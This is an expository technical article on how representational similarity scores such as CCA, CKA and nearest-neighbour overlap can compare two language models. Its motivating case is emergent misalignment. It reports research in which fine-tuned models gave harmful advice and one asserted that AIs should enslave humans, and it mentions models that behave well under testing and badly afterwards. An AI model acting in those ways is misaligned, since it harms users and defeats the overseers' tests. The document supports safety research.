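# Feature universality and representational similarity: can they show that two neural networks share a mechanism?

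## Background: comparing what two networks compute

Neural networks that start from different random numbers, or that different companies build, often behave alike. Representational comparison methods test whether they are also alike inside. A researcher gives two networks the same inputs, records the intermediate numbers each one computes, and measures how closely the two records correspond. The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that the records will generally correspond, because networks with similar training come to encode the same properties of their inputs and perhaps to process them in the same way. AI safety researchers would like to know how much of what they find in a small open model, which is easy to analyze, also holds in a larger one.

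Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from Alibaba, is a chat model with about 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, has about ten times as many. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned the small model (trained it a little further) on a dataset of harmful medical advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, did the same to the large one. Both models then gave harmful answers to questions outside medicine, the small one in 26.8% of 1,344 sampled answers and the large one in 4.48%. The gap means little because the two studies used different questions and different judges, and the small model reached 38.9% on another set of nine prompts. These results leave open whether the two models produce harmful answers in the same way.

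Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples openly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models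 of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Because the effect appears so readily in such different models, it may have the same mechanism in each. Betley and colleagues mention, as one hypothesis, that the same internal features drive harmful behaviour across models.

### The activation matrix

Both models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), each layer reads from the vector, computes something, and adds its result back in:

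$$h_l = h_{l-1} + g_l(h_{l-1})$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, and $g_l$ is the combined computation of that layer's attention heads, which bring in information from the vectors of other tokens, and its MLP, a feed-forward network that transforms the information already in the token's own vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and all information passed between layers goes through it.

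The activation matrix $X$ records a layer's outputs on $n$ inputs. It has one row for each input and one column for each of the layer's $d$ units, where a unit is one coordinate of the layer's output. The layer's representation of the inputs is the way it encodes them, as recorded in $X$. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines nearly every measure it covers as a function of two such matrices.

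Comparing language models requires choosing what counts as an input. One row per token seems natural, but the rows line up only if both models split text into the same tokens, and models from different families usually don't. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) therefore compared only models with a common tokenizer in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Averaging the activations over all the tokens of a response avoids the problem but obscures what happens at particular words.

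The columns are harder to compare. The architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-3B with 36 layers and a width of 2,048. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives 64 layers and a width of 5,120 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. An $n \times 5120$ table can't be subtracted from an $n \times 2048$ one, and it isn't obvious which of the 64 layers to compare with, say, layer 20 of the 36.

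Equal widths would not rescue the comparison either. In an ordinary hidden layer the order of the units is arbitrary: swap two of them, carry their incoming and outgoing weights along, and the network computes exactly the same function. The residual stream allows more than reordering. Suppose layers write to the stream through matrices $W_{\text{out}}$ and read from it through matrices $W_{\text{in}}$. Choose any rotation $Q$, replace every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$ and every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$, and treat the token embeddings and the final readout the same way. The stream now carries $Qh$ where it used to carry $h$, but each reading layer receives

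$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q h = W_{\text{in}}h,$$

which is what it received before. (This ignores the normalisation step in front of each layer, which one can mostly absorb into the neighbouring matrices.) Every column of $X$ has changed and no answer has.

In trained models, the coordinates are not quite as arbitrary as the theory implies. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. This changes little for comparisons between models. Coordinate 17 may be meaningful in both Qwen and Olmo, but nothing in their training would make it mean the same thing in both.

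Reordering and rotation preserve the relations among the rows. If the activations for one prompt are closer to those for a second prompt than to those for a third, they remain closer after any rotation, and the angles between them stay the same. The most widely used similarity scores, such as SVCCA and CKA, compare patterns across the shared inputs, so they don't need to match individual columns.

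### Directions, features and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, or equivalently a vector $v$ of length $d$. The dot product of $v$ with an activation vector measures how far the activation lies along it. The misalignment direction of Haseeb and Tahir is an example. They took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned response, ran a model on both, averaged the residual stream at layer $l$ over the tokens of each response, and then averaged the differences:

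$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}^{\,\text{mis}}_{i,l} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{al}}_{i,l}\right), \qquad N = 50.$$

They warn that such a vector may also pick up differences in content or style between the two sets of responses. A more basic problem for the pair of models above is that the same method gives a vector of 2,048 numbers in the Qwen model and one of 5,120 in the Olmo model, so we can't compute an angle between them without a map from one space to the other.

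A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own behaviour, that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge, the French language, or perhaps the harmfulness of a piece of advice. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each represent a single feature. They also found neurons that respond to several different features, which they call polysemantic. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explain such neurons by superposition: the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for several features. This is possible because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. Features represented along nearly perpendicular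 directions interfere with one another only slightly, as long as few are active at once.

Superposition makes the columns of $X$ an even poorer basis for comparison, since a single column mixes several meanings and the mixture need not be the same in another model. Researchers try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network whose task is to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

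$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\,w_j.$$

The encoder turns the $d$ numbers of $x$ into $m$ numbers $f_j$, with $m$ usually far larger than $d$. In the simplest case, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each $f_j$ by its own direction $w_j$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero for any input, often by penalizing their sum. One SAE that Lan and colleagues used has 32,768 dictionary entries for a layer 512 wide.

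Each entry is a latent, which has an activation pattern (the inputs on which $f_j$ is above zero, and how strongly) and a decoder direction $w_j$. Latents are attractive for comparing models because their activation patterns over the same texts can be compared even when the models have different widths. But a latent isn't necessarily a feature. The training objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a single property that the network uses.

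### Where the universality idea came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made an early attempt to test the idea unit by unit. They trained four image classifiers, all the same variant of AlexNet, from different random initial weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each unit in one network, they then looked in the same layer of another network for the unit whose activations correlated best with its own.

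Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but many units had no partner with a correlation above even a modest 0.5: 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three, and 75% in the fifth. The researchers then dropped the one-to-one requirement and predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Good predictions took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units span the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, while the individual axes differ. This is the same arbitrary choice of coordinates, now in real networks, but the evidence from sparse prediction covers only the first two layers. In deeper layers the predictions were poor whatever the penalty, for reasons the researchers said they did not fully understand.

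In 2020, Olah and colleagues generalized from observations of this sort. They made three claims: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit here is a set of features in the network and the weighted connections between them. Their main example was the curve detector, a unit that fires for a curved line at a particular angle, which they reported finding in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They also explained how it works in InceptionV1. Simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed it through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. When the researchers set the weights by hand to match this account, the result behaved much like the original. They said their three claims were speculative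 and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

The universality claim covers both features and circuits, but the evidence for the two has grown very unevenly. Finding similar features takes two activation matrices, whereas finding similar circuits requires tracing the connections in both networks. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a 2026 conference paper, says that earlier comparisons between models mostly looked at representations within a single layer. It reports that in pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features recover 89 to 98% of the accuracy of the full circuits in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, from the same year, looks for common circuits in language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using the very simple task of comparing two numbers.

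### Same behaviour, same representation, same computation

Saying that two models do a task the same way can mean at least three things. They may produce the same kind of output. Their layers may encode the inputs in the same way, up to a change of coordinates. Or they may share a mechanism, meaning that the same sequence of internal computations produces the output in both.

A toy case shows how these come apart. Two tiny networks each take two bits, $a$ and $b$, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. With ReLU as the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, they compute

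$$A:\ \text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a), \qquad B:\ \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

Both networks are right on all four inputs, so their behaviour is identical, and so are the representations in their final layers. Their hidden layers have little in common. The two hidden units of A give the same activations for (0,0) as for (1,1), while those of B give the same activations for (0,1) as for (1,0). Deleting the second hidden unit from each network makes them fail on different inputs. A then outputs 0 for (0,1), and B outputs 2 for (1,1).

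Real networks can also produce similar outputs through different internal computations. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final readout alone accounts for the difference. Similar outputs don't show whether the models are alike internally. The models may even disagree on other inputs, since the tested ones may simply have been easy.

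If a small model and a large one behave alike, a safety researcher has reason to reuse the small model's tests on the large one. Questions that drew harmful advice from the Qwen model are worth putting to the Olmo model, and a filter that reads the text of answers should work on both. Neither the questions nor the filter helps with a model that behaves well during the test and badly afterwards.

If two models shared a representation, researchers could transfer tools that work on activations from one to the other. For example, they could train a detector for harmful advice on the small model's residual stream and use a suitable map to move it to the large one. Lan and colleagues make the same argument for steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change a model's behaviour. But a layer can hold information that later layers never use. A detector might still work on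 that information, since it only reads the activations, but editing the information would not change the model's behaviour.

A researcher could carry an explanation over from one network to another only if the two shared the computation. The same holds for anything that depends on the explanation, such as a prediction of which untested prompts will trigger the behaviour or a repair that removes the responsible parts. Haseeb and Tahir start by observing that earlier work had found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models but left open whether the same components produce the misbehaviour. They found a partial overlap. They could make the comparison because their models were all fine-tuned from one Qwen model, so "layer 21, head 4" refers to the corresponding component in each.

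Qwen has 36 layers and Olmo has 64, so they have no such common addresses. For these two models, "the same computation" would have to mean something looser, perhaps that corresponding features arise from corresponding earlier features and have corresponding effects on the answer. How close the match must be depends on how the researcher wants to use it. Repairing a model by deleting particular heads requires a close match, but a much looser one could be enough to warn that fine-tuning on a certain kind of data tends to spoil answers to a certain kind of question.

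## Correlation, kernel and neighbour scores: SVCCA, CKA and their relatives

Each of these scores reduces two activation matrices to one number, usually between 0 and 1. They differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a representation that don't affect the score. Every score needs some invariance because the order of a layer's units is arbitrary. But each invariance also hides some real difference, and people disagree about which differences are safe to ignore.

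A made-up example with four inputs is enough to show the disagreement. Suppose that a layer with two units puts the inputs at the corners of a square:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

In representation B the square is rotated and twice as large. In C it is not rotated, but the first axis is three times as long, so the corners lie at $(\pm3,\pm1)$. Most people would call A and B the same representation, but C is a harder case. It still contains both coordinates of every input, and a later layer could recover the square by dividing its weights on the first unit by three. But inputs that differ only in the first coordinate now lie three times as far apart as inputs that differ only in the second, whereas in A the two distances were equal.

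### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s. It starts by centring the two activation matrices $X$ and $Y$, that is, subtracting from each column its mean. It then looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ whose values over the $n$ inputs correlate as strongly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. The search then repeats, with the condition that each new weighted sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer, until the narrower layer has no dimensions left:

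$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yv_i), \qquad Xw_i \perp Xw_j,\quad Yv_i \perp Yv_j \quad (j<i).$$

The $\rho_i$ can be computed directly, without a search. Let $Q_X$ be a matrix whose columns span the same space as those of $X$ but are perpendicular and of length one, and define $Q_Y$ in the same way for $Y$. The $\rho_i$ are then the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$ (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions). The score is the average of the $\rho_i$, or sometimes of their squares. Papers call both versions CCA, but their scores aren't directly comparable, because a correlation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

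The columns of A are perpendicular and have length 2, so $Q_A = A/2$. The columns of C have lengths 6 and 2. Dividing each column by its length removes the threefold stretch, so $Q_C = Q_A$, the product $Q_A^\top Q_C$ is the identity matrix, and both correlations are 1. For A and B, the product $Q_A^\top Q_B$ is a rotation matrix, whose singular values are also 1. CCA is therefore 1 for both pairs.

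CCA scores also stay the same under any other invertible linear map, such as stretching a layer's activations by different factors along different axes or shearing them. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) favoured this invariance in *SVCCA* because it allows comparisons between layers and architectures that have no natural alignment. The usual justification is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, which extends the argument about rotating the residual stream.

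The justification is weaker for transformers, most of which divide the residual vector by something close to its length before each layer uses it. A rotation preserves the length, but stretching one axis generally changes it by a different factor for each input, and no fixed change to the later weights can compensate for that.

### Discarding or down-weighting the noise

A plain average over the $\rho_i$ weights every direction equally, including directions in which a layer hardly varies. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared a layer at various moments in training with the same layer at the end. Many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled, so the directions behind them were probably noise not needed for that performance. The 100 directions that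 stabilised first remained stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least stable ones kept drifting. Averaging over all directions therefore typically makes two networks look less alike than they are.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) runs CCA on only the directions along which each layer varies most. It uses a singular value decomposition to rank the directions of each activation matrix by how much the layer varies along them, and keeps enough of the top ones to account for 99% of the variation. It then runs CCA on these and averages the correlations. Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that this discards little useful information. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and applied SVCCA to a layer of 512 units. Keeping only the 25 leading SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, without retraining.

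The 99% rule is ambiguous, and its two readings can keep different directions. In their main text, Raghu and colleagues describe it as 99% of the variance, which is a share of the *squared* singular values, but in their appendix they add up the singular values themselves. Suppose C were stretched tenfold instead of threefold, so that its singular values were 20 and 2. The first direction would account for 400/404 of the variance, just over 99%, so the variance rule would discard the second direction. The first direction would account for only 20/22 of the sum of singular values, about 91%, so the appendix's rule would keep both.

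SVCCA is 0 between this tenfold C and a copy of A whose *second* axis is ten times as long, because the variance rule keeps only the long axis of each representation and the two long axes are uncorrelated. If the stretch were ninefold, both representations would keep both axes and SVCCA would be 1. Real layers have hundreds of directions, so a single direction crossing the threshold changes the score much less, but the score still depends on a chosen cutoff. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, for example, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) keep the top ten directions of each representation, whatever share of the variance they hold.

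Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, avoids the cutoff. It keeps every correlation and weights it by how much of the layer's activity the matching direction accounts for:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

Here $h_i = Xw_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on synthetic layers that shared some dimensions and had unrelated noise in the rest. As the share of noise grew, the plain average fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA barely changed.

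The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the PWCCA score. Each $\alpha_i$ sums absolute values over individual units, so even a rotation of $X$ can change the score. A linear change to $Y$ has no effect. For A and C, every $\rho_i$ is 1, so the weights make no difference.

The researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five with labels shuffled once, which the networks could only memorise. PWCCA showed, as unit-by-unit comparison had not, that in the later layers the networks trained on true labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true labels, although they had all fitted the same shuffled labels. Even the networks trained on true labels were far from identical in those layers.

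### When the layer is wider than the list of inputs

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, found a more serious problem with invariance to every invertible linear map. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of the same $n$ inputs, each with $p \ge n$ dimensions and rank $n$, meaning that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others'. Then any score with this invariance must give $X$ and $Y$ the same similarity to every third representation $Z$.

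To prove this, we construct an invertible linear map from $X$ to $Y$. We add $p-n$ rows to $X$, perpendicular to the existing ones, to make an invertible square matrix $X'$, and extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. Then $M = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies $XM = Y$, so the score does not distinguish $X$ from $Y$. Less formally, when there are at least as many dimensions as points, a linear map can carry the points to any other arrangement.

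If the columns are centred, $n-1$ dimensions are already enough. For example, we can give each of the same four inputs three random coordinates, then make a second table with new random numbers. After centring, the three columns of either table almost certainly span every pattern over the four inputs that averages to zero. All three canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, even though the two tables are unrelated.

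Language models are wide enough for this problem to arise. If someone ran Haseeb and Tahir's 1,344 sampled answers through both the Qwen and the Olmo model and averaged the activations over each answer, both matrices would have fewer rows than columns. CCA would almost certainly be 1, even if random numbers replaced the Olmo activations. PWCCA would fail in the same way. SVCCA could avoid the problem only if truncation left fewer directions than answers. Using one row per token would give far more rows, but the two models' tokens would have to line up.

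Kornblith and colleagues also objected to the justification for the invariance. A linear change to a network's activations might not matter once training is finished, but it matters during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching an axis changes what the network learns. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to develop the same large directions, so CCA discards something they have in common when it ignores the relative size of directions. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a score should be unaffected by rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, but not by unequal stretching. Under such a score, A and B would be equivalent, and C would differ from both.

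### Comparing pairs of inputs: RSA and CKA

A score with these properties can avoid matching units. It describes each representation by how similar the inputs are to one another, then compares the two descriptions. Neuroscientists had been doing this since 2008 to compare recordings from different brains, under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA). As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, RSA computes a similarity for each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of $n$ inputs in each representation, then correlates the two lists of similarities.

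RSA leaves open how to compare two inputs and how to compare the two lists. The original version compared inputs by ordinary (Pearson) correlation and lists by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the numbers. With two units per layer, correlations between inputs are useless, so the square example uses Euclidean distances instead. In A, four pairs of inputs are 2 apart and the two diagonal pairs are about 2.83 apart. In C, two pairs are 2 apart, two are 6 apart and two are about 6.32 apart. The Spearman correlation between the two lists is 0.87 and the Pearson correlation is 0.56, and both count as RSA scores.

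Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, fixes the recipe. In its linear form the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their centred activation vectors. The $n\times n$ table of dot products is $K = XX^\top$ for one network and $L = YY^\top$ for the other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one reads each as a long list of numbers:

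$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The second form, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, gives the same number from products between units. The two layers can have any widths. For the example, the tables are

$$AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad CC^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10&8&-8&-10\\8&10&-10&-8\\-8&-10&10&8\\-10&-8&8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

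Multiplying them entry by entry gives eight products of 20 and eight of zero, so the numerator is 160. The squared entries add up to 32 for A and 1,312 for C. Hence

$$\text{CKA}(A,C) = \frac{160}{\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{1312}} \approx 0.78.$$

For B, the rotation does not change the dot products, and the doubling multiplies them all by four. The denominator cancels this factor, so CKA(A, B) is 1.

The 0.78 is hard to interpret on its own. Stretching C's first axis without limit, until the second coordinate became negligible by comparison, would lower its CKA with A only to 0.71. So a value between 0.7 and 0.8 can mean either a moderate distortion or the loss of half the dimensions.

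RSA and CKA are close relatives. Kang and colleagues note that RSA on Euclidean distances becomes equivalent to CKA once one adds a centring step. (The distances have to be squared. Subtracting the row and column means from a table of squared distances turns it into the table of centred dot products, apart from a factor of $-2$.)

Kornblith and colleagues also tried a version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, in which the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ is $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows beyond $\sigma$, so a small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are close together. Setting $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance prevents uniform rescaling from changing the score.

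### CKA gives most weight to the directions with most variance

CCA and linear CKA turn out to be the same sum with different weights. Let $u_i$ be the patterns over the inputs that the singular value decomposition of $X$ produces, each of length one, and let $\lambda_i$ be the squared singular values, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. Write $u'_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ for those of $Y$, and $p$ for the smaller of the two widths. Kornblith and colleagues show that

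$$\overline{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}},$$

where $\overline{\rho^2}$ is CCA with squared correlations. Both formulas add up how well each direction of one layer lines up with each direction of the other. CCA counts every pair equally. CKA multiplies each pair by the variance that the two directions explain.

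CKA's weighting by variance can matter a great deal for a behaviour like giving harmful advice. Suppose two layers have eleven directions each. Ten have variance 1 and match perfectly, perhaps because they encode topic, language and sentence length. The eleventh has a tenth of that variance, and it tracks whether the advice is harmful in one model but something unrelated in the other. The squared version of CCA is then 10/11, or 0.91. CKA is $10/10.01$, or 0.999, because a direction with a tenth of the variance in both layers gets a hundredth of the weight. A high CKA between the Qwen and Olmo models on ordinary prompts would therefore be weak evidence about how either encodes harm, unless harm is one of the things along which their activations vary most.

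CKA between trained image classifiers can depend mainly on a very small subspace of their activations. Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks direction by direction and found that the shared subspace consisted mostly of the directions with the most variance. In the layer just before the output, the shared subspace had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes in the dataset.

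### A test: finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues devised a test with a known answer, because arguments about invariance don't settle which score works better on real networks. They trained the same architecture several times from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position.

They trained ten small convolutional image classifiers, each with ten layers, on CIFAR-10, and ten transformers to translate English into German. They then ran the test on the classifiers and on the transformers' encoders. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, and they recorded activations at four places in each sublayer. The table gives the results for the residual stream, the place that matters most for comparing language models.

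| Score | Correct layer, convolutional networks (%) | Correct sublayer, transformers, residual stream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 98.1 |

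CKA became the standard score because of the results in the first column. The test left out the output layer, and guessing among the other nine layers would be right 11% of the time, so the CCA family did about as well as chance or worse. The researchers had used the full training set of images to give those methods a better chance, and no other truncation threshold made SVCCA perform well.

The less well-known results in the second column qualify those in the first. Every score in the table passes on transformers, but linear CKA does worse than all the others. The comparison used 75,804 tokens, which may have been enough for CCA to avoid its problem with wide layers, though the paper does not test that explanation. CKA showed a regular alternation between attention and feed-forward sublayers when measured at a different point in the sublayer, just after a step that rescales each unit by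 its own factor. CCA could not show this alternation because such a rescaling does not change its score. The 99% figure comes from small image classifiers, so it is not direct evidence that linear CKA works for comparing two language models.

The test is also fairly easy to pass. A similarity measure passes if the correct layer scores higher than its neighbours, however low that score is, and all the networks tested share an architecture. There is no established correct matching between layers of networks of different depths, but CKA gave a sensible one in the same study. As the image classifiers became deeper, the added layers seemed to fall between the existing ones. If language models behave the same way, layer 20 of Qwen's 36 would correspond to roughly layer 36 of Olmo's 64. That is an extrapolation from much smaller networks, and a researcher would do better to compute the score for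 every pair of layers.

CKA can also reveal a fault within a single network. When the researchers made a classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, its accuracy dropped, and more than half of the network had representations very similar to the last layer's. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer, and its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding nothing.

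### Nearest neighbours

CKA uses every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are. CKA had also shown only a very weak trend in their early comparisons, so they turned to mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), which measures only how far the models agree on which inputs are most alike.

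For each input $i$, find the $k$ inputs whose activations are closest to its own in the first model, and call that set $S(i)$. Do the same in the second model to get $S'(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S(i)\cap S'(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues mostly used $k=10$ with about 1,000 inputs. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar score that divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets instead of by $k$. If the models share five of ten neighbours for every input, mKNN is 0.5 and the other score is 5/15, or 0.33, so it matters which one a paper uses.

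The invariances of mKNN depend partly on how one measures closeness. With the angle between activation vectors, rotation and uniform rescaling have no effect. With Euclidean distance, shifting all of the activations by a constant also has no effect. mKNN also stays the same under any other change, linear or not, that does not alter the neighbour sets. Stretching A into C is such a change if $k=2$, because the two nearest neighbours of a corner are the adjacent corners in both shapes, so mKNN(A, C) is 1.

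A fourth representation, D, illustrates the effect of stretching. It is A with the *second* axis made three times as long, so it is a tall rectangle, while C is a wide one. The table compares the scores on these shapes.

| Score | A and B | A and C | C and D | Changes that never affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | any invertible linear map, shifts |
| SVCCA (99%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts |
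| PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | uniform rescaling, shifts |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Spearman) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | rotation, uniform rescaling, shifts |
| mKNN (Euclidean distances, k = 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | anything that preserves the neighbour sets |

C and D hold the same information about the four inputs, but they are identical by some scores and mostly different by others. With $k=1$, mKNN drops from 1 to 0 because each corner's nearest neighbour lies across the short side, which runs in a different direction in D than in C. Four points are too few to test mKNN fairly (any two sets of two neighbours out of three must overlap), but the choice of $k$ also matters with realistic numbers of points.

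A larger example shows that mKNN is more sensitive to local structure and CKA to global structure. Suppose that 1,000 prompts form 20 tight, widely spaced clusters, one for each topic, with 50 prompts in each. Moving the clusters relative to one another without changing their internal structure alters most of the large distances, so CKA can fall a lot. mKNN stays at 1 because every prompt keeps its ten nearest neighbours. If the prompts are instead shuffled within each cluster, CKA stays close to 1 because nearly all of the variance lies between clusters, but each prompt keeps only about a fifth of its neighbours. So if a model distinguishes harmful from harmless medical advice within its cluster of medical prompts, mKNN might detect a change in that distinction, but linear CKA is very unlikely to.

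Huh and colleagues connect the two kinds of score with a version of CKA that counts a pair of inputs only if each model places the second among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the first. This score equals ordinary CKA when $k$ covers all the inputs and becomes more local as $k$ falls. When they compared language models with vision models, the trend towards greater alignment in better models became clearer as they lowered $k$. A claim that two models are becoming more alike may therefore hold for their neighbourhoods but be doubtful for their overall geometry.

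### The scores as agreement between linear readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives CCA and CKA, so far described as comparisons of shape, a more practical meaning in terms of what could be read out of the two layers. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units, fitted to predict a target such as +1 for each harmful answer and −1 for each harmless one. Later layers also start by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use information that a linear readout can recover.

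Let $z$ be the list of $n$ target values. The best readout weights from $X$ maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top Xw \;-\; \frac12\,w^\top G_X\,w, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w^* = \frac1n\,G_X^{-1}X^\top z.$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second is a penalty, with the matrix $G_X$ determining what is penalised. We fit a readout $v^*$ from $Y$ to the same target in the same way, and take the dot product of the two lists of predictions, $Xw^*$ and $Yv^*$. We then average this over random targets whose values are independent from one input to the next, and normalise it so that it is 1 when a layer is compared with itself. If the penalty is on the size of the weights ($G_X$ is a multiple of the identity), the result is exactly linear CKA. If it is on the size of the predictions ($G_X$ is the covariance matrix of the units), the result is CCA with squared correlations,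 at least for layers of equal width.

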